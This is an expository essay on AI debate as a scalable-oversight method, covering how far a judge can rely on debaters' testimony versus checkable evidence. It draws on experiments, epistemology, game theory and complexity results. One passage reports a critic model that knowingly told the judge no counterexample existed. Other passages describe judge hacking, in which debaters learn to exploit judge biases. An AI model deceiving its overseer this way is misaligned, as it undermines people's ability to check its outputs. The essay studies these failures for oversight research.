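# How far a judge should rely on debaters' arguments and testimony in AI debate

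## What a debate judge receives and has to decide

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on work that their supervisors cannot fully check. Two capable models, the debaters, argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The judge reads the exchange and gives a verdict, which is used to accept or reject an answer or to reward the debaters in training. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), and most later theory and experiments start from their version.

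Michael (2024), in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, gives the case of someone who asks a model for a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A reader who does not understand the science cannot tell whether the report is right, and so cannot give useful feedback. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. Irving and colleagues distinguish tasks a person can demonstrate, such as classifying an image, from tasks a person cannot perform but can recognise when done well, such as a robot's backflip. In harder tasks, the answers have flaws too subtle for the person to notice. A second model could point out the flaws, but its criticism may be wrong too, and then somebody has to find the flaw in the criticism. In a debate, the models continue this exchange until they reach a point the judge can settle unaided.

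### The 2018 proposal

Both debaters see a question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making brief statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge picks a winner, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing", and the other debater loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about beaches or average temperatures, because each debater picks the line of argument it expects to win on. A short exchange can therefore take the place of reviewing a very large set of considerations, much as an amateur can learn something about which of two strong Go players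 is better by watching one game. Irving and colleagues support this intuition with a complexity theorem about ideal players and a small experiment on images of digits.

The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If the claim holds, the authors hope that at a Nash equilibrium (a state in which neither debater can gain by changing strategy alone) both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They say that whether it holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

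In the proposal, the debaters choose what to argue for and may agree, so neither is forced to lie. A debater who refutes a single point of its opponent's case should win, even if the other points stand. Irving and colleagues suspect that human judges will find this unnatural, because a judge may go on believing an emotionally convincing point after the opponent has shown a lesser one to be misleading. They also worry about belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by how believable its conclusion already seemed. The central claim is therefore about the judge as much as the debaters. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) observes that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one.

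### One debate, move by move

If a critic tells the judge that a program is wrong, that statement is testimony, and it supports the conclusion only as far as the judge trusts the critic. An input on which the program fails is evidence, because the judge can trace it through the code no matter who supplied it. The reasoning from that input to the conclusion (the task demands this output, the code gives that one, so the code is wrong) is argument, and the judge can assess its strength without trusting anyone.

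*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) prints a real debate of this sort in full. In its protocol, a proposer writes a solution and defends it, and a critic declares whether it agrees. The judge rules separately on the solution and on the critic's stance. In the printed debate, the model Qwen3.5-122B played both debaters and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B judged.

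The task was to build a tree with n vertices whose subtree sizes add up to a given number s, or to print "No" if no such tree exists. (A vertex's subtree is the vertex itself and everything below it.) The sum is smallest when every vertex except the root is a child of the root. The root's subtree then has n vertices and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, so the sum is 2n − 1. The proposer's program rejected s as too small only when s was below n, so it failed to reject values from n to 2n − 2.

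The proposer first said it was confident in the solution, which is testimony. It then pointed out that the sum of subtree sizes equals the sum of the vertices' depths. This is a sound argument, because a vertex at depth d belongs to exactly d subtrees. The proposer also worked through a sample input from the problem statement, n = 6 and s = 15, and got a tree with the right total. This is weak evidence, since a program can pass the published examples and fail on other inputs.

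The critic agreed with the proposer and told the judge that no counterexamples existed among valid inputs. This was again testimony, and it was false. In its working notes, the critic had derived the 2n − 1 bound and seen that n = 2, s = 2 would get past the program's check. It then decided to defend the position it had already declared, because its instructions were to always present its position as correct. In its second speech, the proposer partly conceded the point and urged the judge to give the main algorithm more weight than "hypothetical boundary inputs". That is an argument, and a judge can reject it by reading the problem, which requires the answer "No" in exactly those cases.

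The judge tested the program with n = 3 and s = 3. It printed "Yes" and a tree whose subtree sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which total 5. The smallest possible total for three vertices is 5, so the right output was "No". The judge marked both the program and the critic's agreement as incorrect. The hidden tests confirmed this, as the program passed four of ten.

Both debaters' testimony had supported the wrong verdict. Yet the debate seems to have helped, because the same judge model, shown only the program, had retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case and passed it. Elasky and colleagues credit the critic with arguing from the lower bound. The bound appears in the critic's notes, which the record prints together with its speech, but the speech defends the code. If the notes reached the judge, it used the critic's lead and rejected the critic's conclusion. The judge's instructions encouraged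 this by requiring a concrete failing input, with the wrong output traced, before any verdict of "incorrect", and by warning that a proposer defending its own code is likely to be biased.

Whether a debater's statement serves as evidence or testimony depends partly on what the judge does with it. In another debate from the same experiments, the critic traced a correct program but left out one update to a variable, and so reported an output of −1 instead of 3. A judge who repeats the trace will find the error, while one who copies it into the verdict is treating it as testimony. Elasky and colleagues distinguish between treating a critic's speech as a claim to verify and treating it as testimony to summarise, or, in short, between verifying and deferring.

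Some protocols automate part of the judge's checking. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), debaters argue about a story the judge has not read, and the software highlights any passage that matches the story word for word. The judge can be sure that a highlighted quotation is real, but not that it is representative. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that models arguing for wrong answers often quoted strategically and avoided passages that would have refuted them.

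### What experimenters compare debate with

A judge's accuracy after a debate means little without a baseline. The simplest baseline is direct question answering, in which the judge answers with no help. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) explain in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that this separates what the debate added from what the judge already knew. In their own study, they instead ask each judge for an opinion before the debate, which serves the same purpose. Where the debaters have a source text, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, test direct question answering twice, once with the text hidden from the judge and once with it visible.

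The other standard comparison is consultancy, which Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced. A single model or person argues for one of two answers and the judge asks questions, but nobody argues for the other answer. The experimenters assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. They meant this as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training a model on people's ratings of its output. If the raters cannot tell true from false, the model learns to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that ordinary users are already in a consultancy when they decide whether to accept one model's answer.

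Suppose a judge in consultancy accepts the consultant's answer with probability a when it is right and probability b when it is wrong. If consultants are right half the time, the judge's accuracy is ½a + ½(1 − b), or ½ + (a − b)/2, so it depends only on the difference between a and b. Michael recalls an AI judge in early experiments that believed the consultant about 90 percent of the time. If it had believed right and wrong consultants equally often, its accuracy would have been 50 percent.

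In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to argue for. In the 2024 experiments of Kenton and colleagues, it chose the right answer on 88 percent of the questions with a hidden article, 84 percent of the text questions without one, and 71 percent of those with images. A judge who accepted every answer would get the same scores without catching any errors. Because a judge can score well while deferring completely, accuracy on the questions the consultant gets wrong is more informative. Kenton and colleagues concede that assigned consultancy, by contrast, is probably an easy baseline to beat, because it makes the consultant argue for a wrong answer so often.

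### Choices in the protocol

When experimenters assign sides at random, the judge learns nothing about the correct answer from which side a debater defends. But when a capable model chooses its own side, its choice is testimony that is often correct, so the judge has a reason to rely on it. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to choose freely, but experimenters have mostly assigned sides, which guarantees that one debater argues for a wrong answer.

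The timing of turns matters because nobody can rebut the final statement in an alternating debate. With simultaneous turns, neither debater sees the other's current statement. Carro and colleagues use simultaneous turns, arguing that alternation can bias judges towards the second speaker, but Kenton and colleagues compared the two formats in 2024 and found no significant difference.

More rounds give debaters time to narrow a dispute to something checkable, but they also take more of the judge's attention. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues therefore include a penalty for each extra round in the judge's score. Their judge can end the debate at any time and earns log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the probability the judge finally gives to the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Moving from 80 to 83 percent confidence in the right answer just about offsets the penalty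 for one more round. Experimenters may also limit the length of speeches. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) limited critics to 150 words in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*.

The last choice is what the judge can see. In an information asymmetry, the debaters have a source that the judge lacks, so the judge depends on them for the facts. The stories used by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues were about 27,700 characters long, and one round of debate could reveal at most 1.8 percent of that on average. A judge who sees the whole problem depends on the debaters only for work it could in principle do itself, but may do badly. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 for also testing judges who see the whole problem, because very capable systems will probably differ from people in skill and reasoning as well as in access to documents.

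| Experiment | Stance | Timing | Length | Source material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) | assigned | simultaneous openings, then alternating | until the judge stops | hidden story |
| Kenton and colleagues (2024) | assigned; in a variant, one debater chooses | simultaneous; alternating in a variant | three rounds | hidden in some tasks, visible in others |
| Elasky and colleagues (2026) | proposer defends its own answer; critic chooses | simultaneous | two rounds | visible |
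| Carro and colleagues (2026) | assigned | simultaneous | three rounds | none |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | proposer defends its own answer; critic gains if it is rejected | alternating | one critique, sometimes a rebuttal | visible |

### Labelling an answer and rewarding a model

A verdict can label one answer, for example by marking a program as correct or incorrect. If the judge errs, the result is one wrong label. The debaters don't learn from the verdict, so the error rate on a sample of debates is a reasonable estimate of the chance that the judge will err in the next debate of the same kind.

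A judge's verdict can also serve as a reward for training debaters. In the 2026 training runs of Kenton and colleagues, the judge votes eight times on each debate. The proposer's reward is the share of votes in its favour and the critic's is the rest, so if six votes favour the proposer, it receives 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. Training then makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. The judge's random mistakes tend to average out over many debates. But a systematic mistake, such as favouring long critiques, rewards debaters every time they trigger it, so training will tend to teach them to win by exploiting it, which is called judge hacking. A judge's accuracy before training is therefore weak evidence of how well it will judge debaters that have since adapted to it.

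Elasky and colleagues consider it worse for a judge to accept a wrong answer than to reject a right one, because the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. This seems to understate the harm of rejecting a right answer when the critic gains what the proposer loses, because the rejection then rewards the critic for a bad objection.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge the danger in a section titled "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" Their safeguard is the opposing debater, who is rewarded for exposing deception. They argue that rewarding both debaters for honesty would be no safer, because nobody has a prior definition of honesty to reward and the two could collude on consistent lies. They also expect the trained model to answer users without a debate, so any protection at that point has to come from what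 it learned from verdicts during training. Michael notes that experiments had mostly shown supervisors becoming more accurate, while the aim is to train a model to be truthful.

*Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on human-moderated debate, describes the hope that people will understand why an answer is correct, "not deferring much to the model itself". But a judge who could reach that understanding alone would not need debaters. A judge who ignores the debaters does no better than in direct question answering, and one who believes them can be led to whichever answer the more persuasive debater defends. The open question is how far a judge can rely on what debaters say, for which kinds of statement and under which rules, and how much of that reliance is still safe once training rewards debaters for winning.

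## Models of learning from people who want to win

Philosophers have long asked when a hearer is justified in believing a speaker, and economists have modelled speakers who gain by being believed. Both lines of work are relevant to the judge in AI debate, who has to learn from two debaters with opposing interests in the verdict.

### Trust by default or for a reason

Reductionists about testimony hold that a hearer needs independent reason to trust a speaker, such as experience of how often similar speakers are right. The usual objection is that hardly anyone has enough of this experience to justify everything they believe on other people's word. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) describes how Tyler Burge, Richard Foley and C. A. J. Coady avoid this problem by letting hearers trust speakers by default. On Burge's principle, a person may accept what others present to her as true if she understands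 it and has no stronger reasons not to. Goldman is not convinced that default trust is necessary. Small children mostly hear people talk about things they and the speaker can both see, such as a cat or a toy, so they may gather good evidence early that speakers tend to know what they are talking about.

A debate judge doesn't need to settle this dispute. Goldman imagines a driver resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while somebody nearby describes the passing traffic. Both theories allow the driver to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. A debate judge knows from the start that the debaters are rewarded for winning, which is a comparable reason not to trust them by default. The judge also can't use default trust to choose between two speakers who contradict each other, because it supports both.

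Philosophers also disagree about what a hearer should do with her own reasons once an expert has spoken. Some think she should set them aside, since a hearer who overrules a more reliable source on a hunch will usually do worse than one who defers. Others think she should weigh the expert's word with the rest of her evidence. The argument for deferring assumes that the speaker is more reliable than the hearer, and a judge can't be sure of that when a debater gains by persuading her. Weighing therefore seems the better policy for a judge, but if she already doubts a program because of a suspicious loop and the critic then objects to the same loop, she should not count the loop twice.

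### A novice between two experts

Goldman describes a problem close to the judge's. A novice hears two supposed experts disagree. She has no opinion on the subject that she trusts enough to use, and no time to become an expert. To decide whom to believe, she might look at the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, or their track records.

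A source's interests can help a judge decide how far to trust it. Goldman cites a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. But interests don't help a judge choose between debaters, because each side gains exactly what the other loses and so both have the same motive to mislead. Credentials don't help either when one model plays both sides.

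Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Few people in 2000 could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking up. An astronomer who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about eclipses. Hidden tests let a judge check claims about programs in the same way, and a run of debates about programs with known test results shows how often a given critic is right. But training changes the critic, so its earlier record may not show how reliable it is now.

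That leaves the experts' arguments. A novice has what Goldman calls direct justification when she can see for herself that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion. Experts' arguments tend to contain many premises she cannot assess, so he proposes an indirect route. If one expert appears to rebut everything her rival offers, and the rival never manages to answer her, the novice may reasonably infer that the first expert knows more and is therefore more likely to be right, though Goldman calls this sign non-conclusive. He has less confidence in quick, smooth replies, which a well-coached witness can also give, and he cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people pay well for a convincing one.

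Both steps of this inference are weak in AI debate. If one model plays both debaters, a better performance by one cannot show that it has more expertise. And when a protocol assigns sides at random, a more expert debater is no more likely than its opponent to be on the right side. If the debaters are equally able, though, an unanswered objection might still be evidence about the answer itself, because the debater with the wrong answer may run out of good replies.

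Goldman's novice can see that a reply has the form of a rebuttal but cannot tell whether it works. A language model can write such a reply to any point, and if both debaters always do so, the exchange looks the same whichever answer is right. Training on verdicts makes this worse because it rewards debaters for looking superior, much like Brewer's market for demeanour. The indirect sign therefore seems usable mainly when the debaters have not been trained on verdicts and the judge can tell an answer from an evasion, which already requires some grasp of the subject.

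*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two broad ways of deciding whom to believe: assessing the issue oneself and assessing the reliability of the people testifying. Goldman and his successors chose the second because experts have such an advantage over novices on the issue. AI debate is mostly a bet that the judge can assess the issue once the debaters have narrowed it.

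### How much an objection should move a judge

By Bayes' rule, a judge who hears an objection multiplies her odds that the answer is wrong by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how often the critic objects when the answer is wrong, divided by how often it objects when the answer is right.

In an example with made-up numbers, a judge thinks a program is wrong with probability 0.4, so her odds are 0.4 to 0.6, or ⅔. The critic objects to 90 percent of wrong programs and 20 percent of right ones, a ratio of 4.5. If the critic objects, her odds become ⅔ × 4.5 = 3, a probability of 0.75. If it does not, the ratio is 0.1/0.8, and the probability drops to about 0.08.

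| What the judge observes | Chance if the program is wrong | Chance if it is right | Ratio | New probability that it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic objects | 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.5 | 0.75 |
| The critic does not object | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.08 |
| A critic who always objects does so | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| A test input fails when the judge runs it | above 0 | 0 | infinite | 1 |

A critic who always objects leaves the judge at 0.4, even if its speech matches the selective critic's word for word, because it would have objected to a correct program too. The selective critic would have been less likely to do so. If a critic produces a failing test input, its habits and motives no longer matter, because a correct program has no failing inputs. But the judge must run the input herself and know what the output should have been.

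A judge can learn something even from a critic that always objects, by noticing when it fails to produce a failing input. Suppose the critic searches for such inputs and finds one for 70 percent of wrong programs. If it objects without offering one, the likelihood ratio is 0.3/1, and the probability that the program is wrong falls from 0.4 to about 0.17. So a vague objection from a capable and highly motivated critic should make the judge less suspicious of the program. To draw this conclusion, she needs a fair idea of how good the critic is at searching.

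A side assigned at random has a ratio of 1, while a chosen side can have a much higher ratio. In Kenton and colleagues' study, consultants who chose their own side were right on 88 percent of the hidden-article questions. If they erred equally often whichever answer was correct, their choice had a ratio of 0.88/0.12, or about 7.

Nobody had trained those consultants on the judge's verdicts. A critic that gets more reward when the judge rejects an answer has no reason to accept right answers, and some critics do stop conceding during training. Suppose the critic in the example comes to object to 90 percent of right programs as well. Its ratio falls to 1, but a judge who still relies on the old record will move to 0.75 whenever it objects. The protocol of Elasky and colleagues includes a separate ruling on the critic's stance, which lets a critic succeed by agreeing. The critic's choice of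 stance stays informative, though, only to the extent that the judge can tell correct agreement from incorrect agreement.

### Talk that nobody can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* sorts most economic models of direct communication into two families: those in which speakers can withhold information but cannot lie, and those, usually called cheap talk, in which speakers can say anything at no cost and the listener cannot verify it. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, gave the standard analysis of cheap talk. In their model, a sender knows the value of some quantity and sends a message about it, and a receiver then takes an action that affects them both. In every equilibrium, the sender in effect divides the possible values into intervals and reveals only which interval contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford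 and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, found and repaired a mistake in the proof, and the theorem stands.

A small example shows why the message has to be vague. Suppose the quality of a report is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The judge wants the score to equal the quality, while the proposer, who knows the quality, wants a score 0.1 higher. If the judge believed exact figures, the proposer would add 0.1 to each of them, and the judge would soon learn to subtract it. But the proposer can credibly say whether the quality is above or below 0.3. The judge then gives a score of 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above", the midpoints of the two ranges. If the quality is exactly 0.3, the proposer would like a score of 0.4, which is equally far from both. It prefers 0.15 if the quality is lower than 0.3 and 0.65 if it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

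Three intervals are possible with a bias of 0.05, but the judge learns nothing when the bias is 0.25 or more. This agrees with Crawford and Sobel's general result that the receiver, here the judge, does better as the parties' preferences become more alike, provided they settle on the equilibrium with the most intervals.

A debater's interests are further from its judge's than those of any of these proposers, since it wants the same verdict whatever the truth is. If some statement made that verdict more likely, the debater would make it in every debate, and a judge who understood this would ignore it. In equilibrium, then, the debater's unsupported word gives the judge no information. Real judges may take a long time to reach that equilibrium, and the credulous AI judge that Michael recalls evidently hadn't.

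A debater's choice of side can therefore inform the judge only because of something other than the talk itself, such as the risk that false claims will be exposed. A debater that expects the judge to check its claims has reason to pick the side it can defend. A debater that expects her to rely on her existing beliefs does better to pick the side she already favours, and its choice then reflects only her own opinion.

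### Facts that speakers can hide but not fake

Verified quotations and test results belong to the other family of models. Suppose a proposer has run ten tests on its program and can show the judge any of the results but can't forge one. A judge who knows there were ten tests can treat every result she doesn't see as a failure. The proposer's best response is to show every pass, so the judge learns the exact score from a single interested party.

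In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that competition may be unnecessary in situations like this one if the decision maker thinks strategically and is well informed about the relevant facts and the parties' preferences. Being well informed is hard for a weak judge. If she doesn't know how many tests there were, the proposer can run twenty tests and show her only the ten that passed.

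Milgrom and Roberts found that competition is not generally enough to bring out all the relevant information when decision makers are less sophisticated or less well informed. But if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can reduce or even remove the decision maker's need for prior knowledge and strategic sophistication. In the example, a critic who knows about the other ten tests will show the judge the failures even if she suspects nothing. This result is probably economic theory's best support for debate before a weak judge, but it applies only to information the judge can verify.

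Adding a speaker can also leave the listener worse off. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, found that this can happen when disclosing verifiable information lowers the speaker's payoff. Under some conditions, each speaker reveals less when the other reveals more. A word limit may have a similar effect in debate, because each fact a debater includes leaves less room for others.

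### Rules for a debate of two arguments

In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) asked which debate rules most help a listener who can hear only two arguments in total. In their model, five equally weighted aspects of a question each independently favour one of two outcomes, and the right outcome is the one that most aspects favour. Both debaters know all five aspects, and the listener knows none. Each debater can show that an aspect supports its own side, but it can't lie. The best rule gives the wrong verdict in the fewest of the 32 possible combinations of aspects.

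If one debater speaks alone and wins by showing any two favourable aspects, the listener errs in ten cases. She errs in only four if she divides the aspects into two groups (1, 2 and 3 in one, 4 and 5 in the other) and requires both arguments to come from the same group. A debater with three favourable aspects always has two in one group, so a debater who deserves to win always can. The remaining errors occur when exactly two aspects are favourable and both are in the same group.

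| Procedure | Rule | Wrong verdicts in 32 cases |
|---|---|---|
| One debater gives two arguments | Both must come from the same group | 4 |
| Each debater gives one argument, at the same time | The second debater wins if its aspect neighbours the first's on a circle | 5 on average |
| One debater gives an argument and the other replies | Only certain replies defeat each argument | 3 |
| One debater lists three aspects without proof | It wins unless the other shows that one is false | 0 |

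The first three rows give the lowest error possible for each procedure. In the best argument-and-reply rule, neither aspect 1 nor aspect 3 defeats the other, so the same two facts can support opposite verdicts depending on who spoke first. Glazer and Rubinstein explain that a reply can convey more than its literal content, because by answering with one aspect, the second debater in effect admits that it could not answer with a more suitable one.

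People seem to find a counterexample more persuasive when it comes from a place near the original example. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students which city with rising education levels would best answer the claim that education had declined in Bangkok. Half of the 38 students chose Manila over Mexico City, Cairo and Brussels, although nothing in the question made nearby cities more relevant. When Amsterdam replaced Bangkok, 78 percent of another group chose Brussels.

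However, debate loses its advantage in this model if the listener can only use a natural rule. The best argument-and-reply rule is an arbitrary-looking list that nobody would arrive at in ordinary conversation. Under a natural rule, such as "answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with another city outside the Far East", debate produces seven wrong verdicts, while the single speaker, under a rule in the same terms, still produces four.

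In the last row of the table, the first debater's list is testimony, since it proves nothing. The listener can rely on it because a debater with a true majority can always name three aspects that nobody can refute, while a debater without one must include at least one false entry, which the opponent can disprove. Glazer and Rubinstein mention this rule briefly and exclude it from their main analysis, which concerns arguments and counterarguments, but it may be the most useful part of the paper for AI debate. They also report a related result by Barton Lipman and Duane Seppi, who argue that a little provability is enough for an equilibrium in which the listener believes a party unless someone refutes its claim.

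### Feature debates

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) models AI debate directly. A world is a list of features, each with a value between 0 and 1, like the pixels in the digit images of Irving and colleagues. The question is what value some function f of these features takes. The two debaters know the whole world, state answers a₁ and a₂, and then take turns revealing N features each. The judge knows in advance how probable every possible world is, and her final estimate f̂ is the expected value of f given the features she has seen. The first debater's reward is |f̂ − a₂| − |f̂ − a₁| and the second's is the negative of that, so each wants the estimate to be closer to its own answer than to the other's.

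If f depends on at most N features, truth-telling wins, because either debater can reveal all the relevant features alone and the other cannot prevent this. With N + 1 relevant features, truth-telling is no longer guaranteed to win. For some questions the worst-case error is then the maximum possible, and for others the average error is ½. Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which debate works poorly.

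Some questions are unfair to one side. Suppose the answer is "yes" only if ten separate features are all present, each is as likely to be present as absent, and each debater has three turns. If all ten are present, the honest debater can reveal only three, while its opponent talks about irrelevant features. The judge then gives "yes" a probability of 1 in 128, or less than 1 percent. A claim that a program handles every case has this structure.

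Other debates are unstable. If the answer depends on whether the number of features present is odd or even, the judge gives each answer a 50 percent chance until she has seen the last feature. But if she thinks that features are rarely present, she becomes confident after each turn and then changes her mind completely at the next.

A debater can also distract by revealing a problem that would ruin the honest answer if not for an equally unlikely fix. The honest debater then has to spend a turn showing that the fix exists. If the explanation takes five facts, answering that one misleading point uses up five of the honest debater's turns.

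The judge in this model takes every revealed feature at face value and does not consider why the debater chose it. A judge who did would handle the unfair question easily. The opponent had three turns and needed to reveal only one missing feature to win, so if it never revealed one, there was probably none to reveal. The same reasoning applies to the critic who objects but offers no failing input. This inference works only if the opponent would have known about the missing feature.

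Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order in which the debaters speak as a practical check. If this makes a large difference to their rewards, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. A small difference doesn't show that the debate tracks the truth, because in the unfair question the judge reaches the same wrong answer in either order.

Debate works better when the features are independent pieces of evidence. Their likelihood ratios add up on a logarithmic scale, each debater presents its strongest pieces, and the order of speaking no longer matters. Selective disclosure can still mislead the judge. Suppose she starts at even odds, the right answer has ten pieces of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each, and the wrong answer has two with a ratio of 3 each. All twelve together would give the right answer a probability of about 0.86. If each debater has two turns, she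 weighs 1.5² for the right answer against 3² for the wrong one and gives the right answer a probability of 0.2, even though every statement was true and she could have checked any of them. In the model, her error on the logarithmic scale equals the difference between the evidence each side has left unused. She can limit this error if debaters lead with their strongest points and she knows roughly how many relevant features exist, because the remaining evidence can't include anything stronger than what she has already heard.

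Kovařík and Carey leave lies about features out of their analysis. They argue that the opponent can point out a lie, the judge can then test it and penalise the liar, and one such test per debate is enough. This requires a judge who can run the test and does, since otherwise a statement about a feature is cheap talk again. Later experiments measure how often model judges check.

### Debaters who share an error

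The feature-debate model and the five-aspect model both assume that the debaters know the truth. AI debaters often will not, and two copies of one model are likely to be wrong about the same things. Suppose the rule is that one debater lists three aspects, and both debaters wrongly believe that aspect 4 favours the first debater. The first debater lists aspect 4 in good faith, the second does not refute it, and the judge accepts the list.

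Goldman works out what agreement between experts is worth. Let H be the hypothesis that an answer is right, X the event that the first expert believes it and Y the event that the second does. The likelihood ratio for both together is

P(X | H) / P(X | not H) × P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

The second fraction measures what the second expert adds. A guru's disciple agrees with the guru whether the guru is right or wrong, so the fraction is 1 and the disciple adds nothing. The same holds for someone who agrees 40 percent of the time in both cases. The second expert's agreement supports the first expert's claim only if that agreement is more likely when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

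Suppose a proposer and a critic are built from the same model, and the critic endorses 95 percent of the proposer's right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. The critic is then about 1.06 times as likely to endorse a right answer as a wrong one, so a judge who was 60 percent confident in an answer should be about 61 percent confident after the critic agrees. If she treats the critic as an independent reviewer, her confidence will rise much more.

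Assigning the critic to the opposing side ensures that somebody objects, but it does not give the critic knowledge that the model lacks. The critic may search harder and find a real flaw, or it may invent one, so the judge again needs something she can check. Goldman allows that a second expert who starts from the first expert's reasons can still contribute by looking for objections the first never considered and checking whether they are sound. A critic does this when it runs the program on new inputs. Its view of the program then depends partly on what the program does, not only on beliefs it shares with the proposer.

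## Debate rules with proofs, and what they leave to the judge

A judge can sometimes settle a dispute about a program by running it on one input, but most large claims are harder to reduce to a single test. Theorists have therefore designed debates in which a debater splits a large claim into smaller ones, the debate moves to one of them, and the process repeats until the judge can answer the remaining question. If such rules work, the judge never has to accept the original claim just because a debater asserts it.

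### Splitting a claim

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting primes. Suppose a proposer says there are seven primes up to 16, when there are six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). The judge can test whether a single number is prime but has no time to test all sixteen. The rules make the proposer give a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to seven. It says there are four up to 8, which is right, and three from 9 to 16, which is one too many. The critic objects to the second count, so the proposer has to split that range as well. It now says there is one prime from 9 to 12 and two from 13 to 16. The critic objects to the second count again, and the proposer says there is one prime in 13 and 14 and one in 15 and 16. After one more split, it claims that 15 is prime. The judge divides 15 by 3 and rejects the original count.

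She has done four additions and one division. For a count up to a billion, about 30 splits would be enough.

The proposer's counts and the critic's objections are all testimony, but the judge does not have to believe any of them. If the counts for two parts add up to a wrong total, at least one of those counts is wrong, so a proposer that starts with a false count has to defend another false count after every split, provided the critic picks the half with the false count. A critic that objects to a true count gains nothing, because the proposer can defend it with true counts at every split. The judge relies on her own arithmetic and on the critic's ability to find the false half each time.

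### The judge as an oracle

Theorists need a mathematical stand-in for the judge to prove anything about such debates. In 2018 Irving and colleagues used an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, which means its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) instead represents human judgment as an oracle, a black box that answers a yes-or-no question in one step. Debaters can query the oracle too, and their queries represent predictions of what a person would say. Only questions put to actual people count towards the amount of human supervision.

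The black box is the reason for having two debaters. In 1992 Adi Shamir proved that a weak verifier can check the answers of a single powerful, untrusted prover on a huge class of problems. But the verifier in his proof works from the full mathematical definition of the computation, and nobody can write one for human judgment. As Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, Shamir's theorem is false for computations that may call on a black box. Two competing provers can make up for this, because each has a reason to show where the other went wrong.

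### What perfect debaters could establish

Write H for the judge's algorithm and q for the question. A judge who works alone computes H(q). If a proposer may offer a statement x for her to check, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x) = 1. If a critic may then reply with y, the answer is yes when some x makes H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible y, or in other words when the proposer has a statement that survives every reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every":

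∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

The first two cases correspond to the complexity classes P (problems a computer can solve in polynomial time) and NP (problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time). When the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the formulas cover PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time. PSPACE includes counting primes and perfect play in any game with a polynomial limit on its length. Irving and colleagues prove that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge with whom optimal debate gives the right answer. The proof takes two lines because it is a textbook result that such formulas can express every PSPACE problem.

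Optimal debate here means debate between players with unlimited computation. To find the false half of a count up to 2ⁿ, the critic must know the true count for each half. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10³⁰ for numbers of 200 binary digits. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results as analogies and do not expect practical systems to reach all of PSPACE.

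### How much of the debate the judge has to read

A debate of polynomial length may still be much too long for a person to read. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, ask how few bits of the input and transcript a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, and call this number the debate query complexity. Their main theorem is

PSPACE/poly = { f : DQC(f) ≤ O(log n) }

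where f is a yes-or-no problem, DQC(f) is its debate query complexity and n is the length of the input. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with one addition: the computer also gets a hint of polynomial length, which may depend on how long the input is but not on what it contains. So any problem that an efficient debate can decide at all, it can decide while the judge looks at a number of bits that grows only with the logarithm of the input.

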